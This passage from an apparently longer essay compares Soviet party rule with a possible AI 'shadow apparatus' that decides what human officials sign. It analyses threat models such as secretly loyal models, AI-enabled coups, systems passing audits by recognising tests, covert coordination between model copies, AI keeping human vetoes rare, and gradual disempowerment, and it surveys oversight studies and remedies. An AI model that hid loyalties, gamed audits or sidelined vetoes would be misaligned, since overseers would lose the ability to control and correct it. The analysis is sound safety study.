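The case depended on whether the party had been a state structure, which Yeltsin could dissolve under his executive powers, or a political party, which only the Constitutional Court could suspend (Tracy 1993, *Prospects for an Independent Judiciary*). Yeltsin's November decree had asserted that the CPSU "was never a party" but a special mechanism for exercising political power.

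The Institute for Law and Public Policy's *Solutions from the 90s* reports that the court treated the party's leading structures differently from its local primary organisations. The leading structures had "appropriated state power" and kept the constitutional authorities from working normally, so the president could lawfully dissolve them. The judges struck down the order dissolving the local organisations, which members had formed where they lived. They left disputed property to other courts and declined to rule on whether the party as a whole was constitutional, because it had in fact fallen apart in August and September 1991.

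The word "appropriated" implies that the power had always belonged to the state organs. The court in effect adopted the dormant-powers view as a matter of law, but its finding is little evidence of whether those organs could have used the power.

Three of the thirteen judges wrote dissents. One of them, Anatoly Kononov, thought the court had been too lenient. He argued that the primary organisations had approved the leaders' unconstitutional decisions and helped carry them out, so it was wrong to blame only a "narrow group of communist functionaries". He called the refusal to judge the whole party a denial of justice, and believed the party could qualify as a criminal organisation.

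Viktor Luchin objected to the president's conduct instead. He thought Yeltsin had taken a discretionary power that no law gave him and punished a party in ways the law did not provide for. Luchin agreed that the court was right to avoid judging the party as a whole, but he called the decision a situational compromise with contradictory legal grounds.

Boris Ebzeev agreed that the activities of the party's governing bodies could not count as constitutional. But he argued that only a court could impose restrictions on them, so the executive could not act against them at its own discretion. He added that the judges needed criteria for finding a party unconstitutional and had not worked them out.

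Luchin and Ebzeev have the stronger argument about procedure, because Yeltsin acted first and the court found a legal basis a year later. On the facts, Kononov was right that the court drew too sharp a line between leaders and members, because the leadership relied on party members inside every ministry and factory. But most of the party's 19 million members had no say in what the Politburo decided, and many had joined to advance their careers.

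One of the judges in the majority, Gadis Gadzhiev, later said that the decision was "largely dictated by political reasons". Almost twenty years after the trial, he told the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* that the judges had looked for a reconciling solution because they feared that condemning the entire party would seriously split society. Party members and their families made up so much of the population. His remark makes the ruling weaker evidence about where the party's leadership ended and its membership began. It casts less doubt on the finding that the leaders had exercised state power, because the party's own papers support that finding.

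Both sides claimed victory. Gennady Zyuganov used the right to organise locally, which the compromise had preserved, to rebuild a national Communist Party in 1993. The former political prisoner Vladimir Bukovsky dismissed the whole trial as a charade, according to Riddle's *Russia's lost guardian*.

The court itself was a state organ with large powers on paper, but its authority lasted only while others respected it. In January 1992 it struck down Yeltsin's merger of the police and security ministries, and he dropped the plan. In September 1993 he dissolved the Russian Congress by decree, and the court ruled against him again. This time he ignored the ruling, sent tanks against the parliament building and suspended the court. The army obeyed him, even though the Congress had been elected in contested elections and the constitution still entitled it to decide any question of state.

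## What it would mean for AI systems to rule behind human officials

AI systems could in principle make government decisions as the Soviet party did, while human officials kept their posts and signed the documents. An AI shadow apparatus is a set of AI systems that in practice makes the decisions human officials formally make.

For AI systems to rule behind human officials, their output must regularly settle decisions that the officials keep the formal power to make, and the officials must be unable in practice to refuse the output or replace the systems. A finance minister who follows a program's forecast every month, but could ignore it or buy a different one, is only taking advice. An official can nearly always refuse in the literal sense, so whether she can refuse in practice depends on the consequences. If refusing would create a ruinous backlog or end her career, she may sign a draft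 even when she thinks it is wrong.

The definition also leaves out machines that decide openly. If the law lets a computer issue speeding fines without anyone's signature, no official is presenting the computer's decisions as their own.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not disempower people who keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and call some existing AI systems "de facto centers of power", because these systems screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with little human involvement. These examples show that AI output settles many cases, but a bank that could drop its scoring program next month still has effective authority over its loans.

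### Whose power it would be

An official who cannot refuse an AI system might be in any of three situations, which would need different remedies.

The AI system may serve a human faction. Whoever trains it, writes its instructions or controls its data then decides what the officials sign, and the AI serves as that group's staff, much as the Central Committee's departments served the Politburo. The faction might use a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to favour someone that developers trained into the model, but cruder methods could also work. A commentary on Albania in European Western Balkans (2025) warned that a government with sole control of the data and no independent watchdog could let patronage networks operate behind a façade of innovation. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a lawful version. If legislators' offices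 use AI mainly to write up what party leaders or interest groups want, they hand their own power to them.

The system may instead pursue aims of its own, without orders from anyone, because training gave it an objective its developers did not intend. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra resources or continued operation might help such a system achieve many different goals, though they add that a capable AI need not seek power. The telltale sign would be drafts that kept favouring a result nobody had requested, particularly one that made the system harder to remove.

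AI systems could also come to rule without anyone planning it. A ministry might cut its drafting staff because the AI's drafts are good, and five years later no one there can do the work or judge it. Writers on AI call the society-wide version gradual disempowerment. "Rule" is an odd word for this, since the system may have no aims, but effective authority depends on what determines decisions, not on motives. The official is just as unable to decide otherwise as if someone had planned it.

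These situations can also follow one another. Soviet officials took business to the Politburo during the civil war largely because it was quick, and Stalin inherited this arrangement. A faction could likewise take over an AI system that ministries had come to depend on for innocent reasons.

### The party's functions and their AI counterparts

| Function | The Soviet party | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
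| Choosing officials | Approved appointments and dismissals for listed posts | Could rank candidates and write their assessments |
| Drafting decisions | Departments prepared resolutions and draft state decrees | Could draft most documents in any ministry |
| Presence in every office | Party groups and members inside state bodies | Could run as the same model in every office |
| Control of information | Collected reports and restricted who saw them | Could read all the files and summarise them for officials |
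| Command of force | Directed the army, the police and the KGB | Have no recognised command over anyone |

An AI system might handle appointments better than the party's personnel staff, who often did not know the people they were vetting, because it could read every file. But the party could also veto appointments and block dismissals, which is more power than ranking candidates. To have the same power, an AI would need officials who treated its assessments as binding.

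Drafting is weak evidence of power, even though it looks like the closest match to party rule. The foreign minister and the KGB chairman helped write the papers for the Bukovsky exchange, but the Politburo made the decision. Soviet ministries drafted documents constantly without ruling. An AI that writes everything is therefore more like a ministry's staff than like the Politburo, unless its draft is also adopted when somebody objects.

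The party needed discipline to make its members in different offices act alike, and they sometimes disobeyed. Copies of one model may behave alike without being told to, because they had the same training. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions that share a model may also fail together. But copies with different instructions and files can recommend opposite things. Similar behaviour doesn't show that the copies are coordinating, though if forty ministries made the same mistake, the effect on the public would be much the same whether or not they had coordinated.

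AI may gain the most influence by controlling information. If one system summarises the file and also drafts the decision, the official has nothing to check the draft against. Stalin avoided this dependence on his ministers by questioning factory directors and regional police officers himself. A minister who still talks to applicants and junior staff has a similar check.

The comparison is weakest on the use of force. Party leaders could have an opponent arrested, and the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because army units would not attack. An AI system would have to rely on the state's police and soldiers, who would carry out its decisions because an official had signed them. If the official refused to sign, they would have no reason to obey the system.

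AI systems also lack the party's public claim to rule, which helped officials decide whom to obey. No constitution gives AI systems a right to office, so officials can legally ignore their instructions.

The party consisted of people, who had careers to protect and could quarrel, take bribes, defect or go to prison. The Central Committee could turn on Khrushchev because its members had interests of their own. Copies of a model may not divide in this way, and the police cannot arrest them. But people can run the same case through a model again with one fact changed, keep a complete log of its outputs, retrain it or switch it off, none of which they could do to a party secretary. They can do this only if they control the computers the model runs on, and a ministry that rents its AI from a company may not control them.

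The Soviet industrial ministries are a better parallel than the party for a case in which officials come to depend on AI without anyone planning it. The ministries had no army and no claim to lead the country. Khrushchev abolished most of them, but his successors restored them. Officials who depended on an AI system could likewise restore it after removing it, even if it had lost every open conflict with them.

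### An invented example: 400 decisions a week

Suppose a housing minister decides 400 appeals a week about housing grants. An AI system drafts every decision, and she rejects four of the drafts, or 1 per cent. If she spends ten hours a week on this, she has ninety seconds for each decision.

It is tempting to conclude that her authority is nominal. But the refusal rate depends on two quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts she would reject if she studied the whole file, and *c* the share of those that she actually catches. Assuming she never refuses a draft that she would have approved after full study, the refusal rate is *r* = *e* × *c*. The ministry's records show only *r*, and very different situations produce the same value:

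| Drafts she would reject after full study | Drafts she refuses | Refusal rate | Decisions signed against her own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1% | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 1% | 36 |
| 200 | 4 | 1% | 196 |

If only four drafts a week are wrong by her standards, she catches them all, and the system may be applying her policy well, as a competent civil servant would. If 200 are wrong, she is signing almost all of them.

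An audit can estimate *e*. The ministry picks 100 signed decisions at random, and officials who have not seen the drafts decide the same appeals from the full files, following the minister's written policy. Even careful officials will disagree about some cases, so a second team has to decide the same appeals to show how much disagreement is normal. To estimate *c*, someone can secretly give the minister twenty drafts that plainly break her policy, count how many she refuses, and withdraw the rest before they take effect. This test probably makes her seem better at catching errors than she is, because planted errors tend to be more obvious than real ones.

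She may still rule even if she catches only two of the twenty. The Politburo's members did not study most of what went out in its name either. If she tells the system to give more weight to families with children, and the next week's drafts change accordingly, she is deciding the policy, even though she leaves individual mistakes uncorrected.

The minister's authority looks much weaker if she cannot change the instructions or if her refusals have no effect. It is therefore worth tracking whether the four drafts she refused stay refused or return in new wording until she signs. The prime minister's office might also demand a written explanation whenever she refuses but never when she signs. Open conflict is the most informative of the four tests of a nominal organ and usually the rarest, but here the minister can start one whenever she likes by refusing a batch of drafts.

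To find out whether she can replace the system, she could switch it off for two weeks. If her staff can decide only 100 appeals a week, the backlog will reach 600. That may be tolerable if no deadlines pass, and she could hire more people. If nobody left in the ministry knows how to decide an appeal, she cannot replace the system soon, even if she has the legal power to do so.

The remaining question is who, if anyone, can change the drafts when the official cannot. If the ruling party's office writes the system's instructions, that office has effective authority and the AI is its tool. If the supplier can change the drafts by updating the model, the supplier has at least potential power over the ministry. If no one can make lasting corrections to the drafts, the ministry either depends on a system that nobody controls or faces one with aims of its own. The refusal rate would not distinguish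 between these cases.

### AI in government in 2026

Legislators and officials already use AI a good deal. Schneier and Sanders report that in 2023 a Brazilian council passed the first law written entirely by AI, and that within about a year 20 per cent of state legislative staff in the United States were using AI and another 40 per cent were considering it. The French government has built a model to help parliament deal with amendments. Judges in several countries have consulted AI, and some may have no duty to disclose it.

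The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, did not know that ChatGPT had written the text of the law. The councillors could still have amended or rejected it, and they could repeal it later, so the decision to have the law remained theirs. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are already "being governed with AI" but will not be fully governed by it soon. That seems fair for the cases they list, in which a person or agency chose to use the system and could stop.

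The United Arab Emirates has given AI an unusually prominent official role. According to the Dubai Media Office, a National Artificial Intelligence System became an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, in January 2026. Later that year the cabinet added 32 specialised AI advisers, which assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the cabinet and recommend what to do, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The announcement does not specify whether ministers must approve every decision before it is issued.

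Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes a plan to move half of government sectors to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers' performance assessments will depend partly on how well and how quickly they adopt it. People, not AI, will make those assessments, but a minister who often overrides the AI may seem to be resisting the plan.

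A federal decree-law that the government announced in December 2026 is more restrictive than the plan. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that AI may analyse and recommend but may not exercise discretionary powers. People must oversee its output, and anyone legally affected by a decision must be told about any substantive part AI played in preparing it. The law and the plan could be compatible if "autonomous" decisions only involve checking whether an applicant meets fixed conditions. But many conditions are less fixed than they look, and officials could present a judgement as a routine check.

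On paper, ministers in the Emirates make every decision that calls for discretion. The cabinet itself follows the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, on the largest questions, and it announced the plan for agentic AI under his directives. An AI that advises such a cabinet is far from ruling behind it. AI tools likewise had influence at most in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, where they "shaped discussion" at an Executive Council meeting in September 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). A shadow apparatus would be more likely to develop in routine work, where there are many decisions and no senior official is watching. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* describes another AI system, approved in April 2025, that is supposed to speed up law-making by up to 70 per cent. Officials can still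 read as carefully as before if the time saved comes from drafting, but if it comes from reading, they will be approving more than they understand.

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has less power than its title suggests. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Its avatar then gave a speech in parliament describing its role as helping people rather than replacing them, according to Semini (2025), *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. But the decree that named the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, according to DW. The opposition went to the Constitutional Court over who would answer for Diella's decisions, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*.

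A year later, AI in procurement was still mostly a plan. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of autumn the following year in Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, while Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported a start "within the autumn". In a speech published as Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on a new electronic system was about to begin. Diella would supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, drawing on more than forty public registers. According to the government's summary, humans will still make the decisions, but according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama*, he is aiming for procurement entirely through AI. If both descriptions turn out to be true, officials may do little more than sign off on what the AI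 has decided.

For now Diella is closer to the reverse of a shadow apparatus, because people hold the power behind a machine that has the official title. By September 2026 the state agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

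Many governments have responded to such worries by requiring a person to review the machine's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems that authorities use to assess benefit claims, asylum applications or evidence. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, reviewers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

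These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses. A system that advises a cabinet on general policy, like the Emirates' system, would probably not be on the high-risk list anyway.

Article 14 protects the reviewer's ability to refuse, which would help keep an AI system from ruling behind human officials, but it doesn't give her more than ninety seconds to review each file.

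An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency might try to get around it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer produces. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score could itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked beyond the body that formally made the decision, as American judges did when they treated China's Communist Party as part of the state.

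Studies of people who review computer decisions give mixed results. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. As with the imaginary minister, the number alone doesn't prove that the clerks had no authority. It is more worrying that some clerks lacked the time to question the result or feared what their superiors would say.

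*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how well reviewers catch a system's errors, which the Polish figure could not show. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 45 per cent, so experience helped, but not nearly enough to make review reliable.

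Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. A technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. One likely reason is that they had heard what the caller alleged, which the score did not take into account, whereas the radiologists were judging the same image as their supposed AI.

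People may not defer to machines more than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had recently made discrimination a prominent issue. A brief experiment cannot reproduce the effect of working for years with a system that is usually right.

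Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He worries that a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. A review requirement could also help create a shadow apparatus, since it keeps a human's name on decisions the system makes. These problems support Green's proposal that an agency should have to show that its reviewers can correct a system before relying on them to do so. They aren't a good argument for removing reviewers, because the Allegheny screeners did catch mistakes.

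## Whether such AI rule would be hidden or gradually accepted

If AI systems began making decisions that officials still signed, the public might never find out, or it might watch the change happen and get used to it. Writers on AI who expect concealment usually describe AI that secretly serves an ambitious person, while those who expect acceptance describe AI that spreads through government because it is useful.

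People can also fail to notice power that nobody is concealing. A ministry may depend on its drafting system for years without anyone noticing, because no one has audited the drafts. Concealment requires a person or system trying to keep the arrangement secret, so it can fail in ways that inattention cannot, for example when a conspirator talks.

### The argument for concealment

The argument has three premises:

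1. People would resist AI systems that openly held power over them.
2. The systems, or the people they serve, could hide that power.
3. Whoever benefits would rather hide the power than face resistance, at least until nobody could undo it.

If all three are true, AI rule would stay hidden until it was secure.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most detailed case that such AI rule could be hidden. It describes how a small group might use AI to seize a state. A secretly loyal system would work for someone other than the ministry or army that uses it. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to plant such a loyalty.

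In April 2025 Forethought judged that an executive would find it very difficult to build a secret loyalty into AI systems. It took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover. The task would become much easier once AI systems did most of a company's research, because the executive could order them to do the work and few people would be left to see it. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next one it helped to build. A whole AI workforce can derive from a few systems, so the loyalty might be in place long before any government bought and tested the product.

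Methods of detection will improve too, as Forethought acknowledges, but it worries that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or no access to the model's internal workings and training data. Whether AI rule could stay hidden therefore depends heavily on how far ahead one company is. If several companies are about equally capable, they can examine each other's systems, and a government can buy from more than one of them.

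Forecasters have written a fictional scenario in which such a plot begins in secret and is gradually accepted. The head of the leading AI company uses an unmonitored copy of its model to retrain the others in his favour, and gets the access he needs by pretending to investigate spies. The government then puts a committee in charge of the company, but the systems still work for him and pass every audit because they recognise the tests. They improve his press coverage, undermine his rivals and help him become an adviser to the president, whose other advisers he gradually replaces. By the end, the president has only legal authority, and the public has learned this in small steps and accepted it.

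One objection to the story is that slightly biased news and slightly bad advice would not change a political system much, while the people who were losing would notice anything stronger. This seems right for an AI with roughly the political skill of a good human operator. The objection is less convincing for an AI that advises all sides at once, since it could mislead each opponent separately and nobody would see the pattern.

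Forethought and the forecasters both describe AI that serves a human, so their arguments apply only partly to AI with aims of its own. An executive who plants a secret loyalty in an AI has to do things that other people may notice, such as asking for access or switching off monitoring. If an AI's aims went wrong in training, auditors have no conspirator to catch. But the AI also has no patron to protect it from them, and its developers have good reason to look for the fault. The two cases can also overlap. Forethought notes that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that the systems might later take power for themselves.

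People are less certain to resist visible AI authority than the argument assumes. In a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51 per cent of European respondents and 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, while 60 per cent of American respondents were opposed. The survey predates widely used chatbots, and some respondents were probably expressing a low opinion of politicians. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that opinion was also divided in later surveys on jobs, trust and governance. If opinion differs this much between countries, AI rule might need to be hidden in some but not in others.

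Hiding also has disadvantages. A hidden ruler cannot give orders in its own name, and exposure would probably destroy more trust than an open request for authority would have. Secrecy therefore makes sense mainly for things that people would refuse if asked. For example, an executive who wants his company's AI system in every ministry can sell it to them openly, and needs to hide only that the system is loyal to him.

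### Would officials need to know whom they obeyed?

The Soviet party could not have ruled every district in secret, because factory directors, policemen and prosecutors all had to know that a party secretary's instruction came first. If AI rule also required officials to know whose instructions came first, it could stay hidden only if those officials were a small circle, like the one that agreed to defer to Deng Xiaoping.

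AI that works through its own copies could avoid much of this problem. Suppose a police chief and a prosecutor each receive a memo from their own office's AI system recommending the same arrest. Each thinks he is following his own staff. Neither has to know that the same model wrote both memos, or that it has any authority. The copies could agree without any public doctrine because they were trained the same way, and each official would only have to accept the memo from his own office.

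The copies would still have to coordinate on particular cases. Common training might make them favour the same kinds of outcome, but the police copy would not know from training what the prosecutor's copy had learned that morning. They would need a channel between offices, which a security team might find. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 separated AI agents communicating without permission, though the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

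A hidden AI would have more trouble with an official who refused to cooperate. A party secretary could tell a stubborn director that the party had decided, and the director understood this as an order. A hidden AI could rewrite the draft, bring up new facts or get another copy of itself to persuade the official's superior, but it could not give an order without revealing its authority. Copies could therefore help it much more with routine business, where nobody objects, than in an open conflict.

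Force widens the gap, because a hidden system needs an official's signature before police or soldiers will act. In Forethought's worst cases, this dependence is gone because autonomous weapons have replaced many of the soldiers. They would not have to replace all of them, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. Until something like this happens, an AI that rules through paperwork can lose to any minister who stops signing and has the support of the police.

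Repeated audits are also less useful when offices use copies of the same AI, because the copies would hide a secret loyalty in the same way, and a test that misses it in one ministry will probably miss it in the next. As an invented example, suppose an audit of one office has a 5 per cent chance of uncovering the loyalty. If fifty audits were independent, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. In the extreme case, where every audit repeats the same test with the same result, the chance stays at 95 per cent.

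However, a single successful audit would expose every copy. When a member of a human conspiracy confesses, the police still have to find the others, who may have hidden or changed their plans. With an AI, investigators would already know which model to look for and which offices were using it. But they might not be able to remove it if the ministries could no longer work without it.

### The argument for gradual acceptance

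The rival argument does not need a plot:

1. Offices that hand decisions to AI do better than offices that do not.
2. Each step is lawful and public.
3. Formal authority stays with people, so no single step looks like a transfer of power.
4. Going back becomes more expensive with every step.

AI would then come to settle most decisions in full view, and people would go on voting and signing.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this outcome. It argues that states have served their citizens tolerably well partly because states need them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and even a totalitarian regime needs human police. This dependence may matter more than elections. The soldiers who would not attack in August 1991 are an example of how it limits rulers.

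AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens by doing the work and producing the taxable profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes tend to be less responsive to them. An AI-run state might at first look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

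People might notice AI rule emerging and still fail to stop it because, Kulveit and colleagues argue, each attempt can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays the money to citizens who have lost their jobs. The citizens keep their incomes, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend part of their growing wealth on influencing the law and public opinion. This does not show that every remedy would fail. A country could combine such payments with stronger legal protection for voters.

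The argument that institutions gain by delegating to AI is strongest for companies and armies, which can lose to a rival that moves faster. A housing ministry has no such rival, because applicants cannot take their appeals to another ministry if it decides them slowly. Pressure on it to delegate has to come from a tight budget or from superiors, as in the United Arab Emirates, where ministers' assessments depend partly on adopting AI. A government can relax this pressure by changing its own rules, but it cannot relax the pressure from a foreign army that way.

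*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how the same outcome could arise without competition. In this account, a single AI with the goal of improving people's welfare could rationally leave them in formal charge while removing their real influence. Because a human veto can interrupt the AI's work whatever its goal is, the AI has a reason to make vetoes rare. The public would see a helpful system that people seldom overruled, which would look the same as if people were simply satisfied with it.

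Keeping formal authority with people offers some protection, as the Soviet republics showed when they finally used their constitutional powers. But the legal right to take back a decision is of little use without people who know how to make that decision, and many local soviets had too few such people.

A hypothetical calculation shows how that ability might disappear. Suppose a ministry receives 400 appeals a week and its staff could decide all of them by hand. It installs an AI system, stops hiring, and loses 15 per cent of its remaining staff each year.

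| Years after installing the system | Appeals the staff could decide each week | Weekly backlog if the ministry switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 | 340 | 60 |
| 5 | 177 | 223 |
| 10 | 79 | 321 |

The staff shrinks by the same modest percentage every year, so no one year stands out as the time to object. The figures also leave out the skill that remaining staff lose when they stop practising the work. Reversal gets harder by default, but a government that saw the problem could keep it possible by paying to retain forty experienced people in the ministry and training more when it needed them.

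Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that if AI could do most human intellectual work, institutions would rationally do without human deliberation. Visible crises would keep drawing money and experts away from slower problems, and deliberation would seem to take too long. Elections would continue, and representatives would ratify what the AI systems recommended.

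In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. With rules that let people contest decisions and that protect attention for important problems, this takes 25 to 35 years. These figures come from equations he wrote to model the process, so they reflect his assumptions and should not count as forecasts. His proposed remedy is more useful than the figures. He wants protected budgets for long-term institutions and a requirement that people deliberate over some decisions even when a machine would be faster, because the ability to deliberate fades without use.

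### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that it leaves out politics. The paper describes pressures that reinforce each other but few that push back, as if society would not resist its own decline. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, and may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

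He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI might take over decisions in one place and be banned from making them in another. This is a serious problem for predictions of a smooth, global process.

The history Jedlička cites does not clearly favour resistance, though. As he notes, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the machines spread. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who would defend the technology because their jobs and investments depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could eventually let a state stop unrest before it grew. But this applies only after the state has acquired such systems, and the police and voters are still human in the early years, when reversal is still easy.

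A different objection is that acceptance might not be a loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Citizens who got fair and quick decisions on their housing grants might reasonably not mind who made them. But someone would still have to be able to tell when the decisions stopped being fair, and to change them.

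*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how readily people hand over their judgement to AI. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depended on their values. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

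Even the most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, and the researchers give "it wasn't me" as a typical remark.

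Users who chose to submit feedback also rated these conversations higher than average. This supports the idea that people can willingly hand over their judgement even when nobody hides anything from them. In a related test, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes still preferred the more disempowering answer, which suggests that ordinary training will not reliably prevent this.

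In the same feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, for example, or users may have come to trust AI more.

This is weak evidence about government, because the users were consumers, often asking about their private lives, while a civil servant has rules to follow and a superior to answer to. A single conversation also cannot show whether someone has come to depend on a system over several years. The most common problem was a chatbot agreeing too readily with what users already believed, which is nearly the opposite of a machine imposing its own decisions. The study's most useful finding here is about approval, because if people like the exchanges in which they give up the most judgement, their satisfaction is a poor sign that they are still in charge.

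### Public refusals to give AI authority

Prominent leaders have publicly rejected giving AI authority over the gravest decisions. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, told a Vatican meeting that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must never be delegated. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed confronting a faceless entity.

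In a speech shortly before a weapons conference in Geneva, the Pope urged governments there to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned in August that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously.

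EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to keep AI under human control at a November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, where Donald Trump opposed global regulation. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed on one point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

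These statements count against one version of acceptance, in which governments formally hand power to machines. They count much less against the version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people keep formal power in it. An officer who approves each target in a few seconds satisfies a rule that a human must be "involved". The officer's approval would fail the Pope's stricter standard, since he asked for human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible".

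China's position also has an obvious political motive, since its Communist Party publicly claims leadership over everything and could hardly welcome a rival, human or not. Yet the party could use AI extensively as its own apparatus and still keep its promise of "human control", because people in the party would be giving the instructions and the promise does not specify which humans must have control, or how many.

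Public refusals can still matter. In 1975 the Polish dissidents who wrote the Letter of 59 wanted to keep a constitution they could cite against the party. A government's public promise that machines will not decide cases similarly helps a citizen whose case a machine has decided. Courts and journalists can ask for proof that the promise was kept, and a minister who admits that nobody read the file is admitting that the government broke it.

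The same promises could encourage concealment. If a ministry depends on AI for decisions that the government has said only people will make, its officials have a reason to describe the system as an assistant and to avoid measuring how often they overrule it. They would keep the arrangement hidden to protect themselves, even if no AI deceived anyone.

### An accepted role with hidden decisions

The Soviet party said openly that it led the country but kept most of its particular decisions secret. AI rule could be similar. Everyone would know that ministries relied heavily on AI, and many people would approve, but hardly anyone could find out which decisions AI had settled or whose interests had shaped them.

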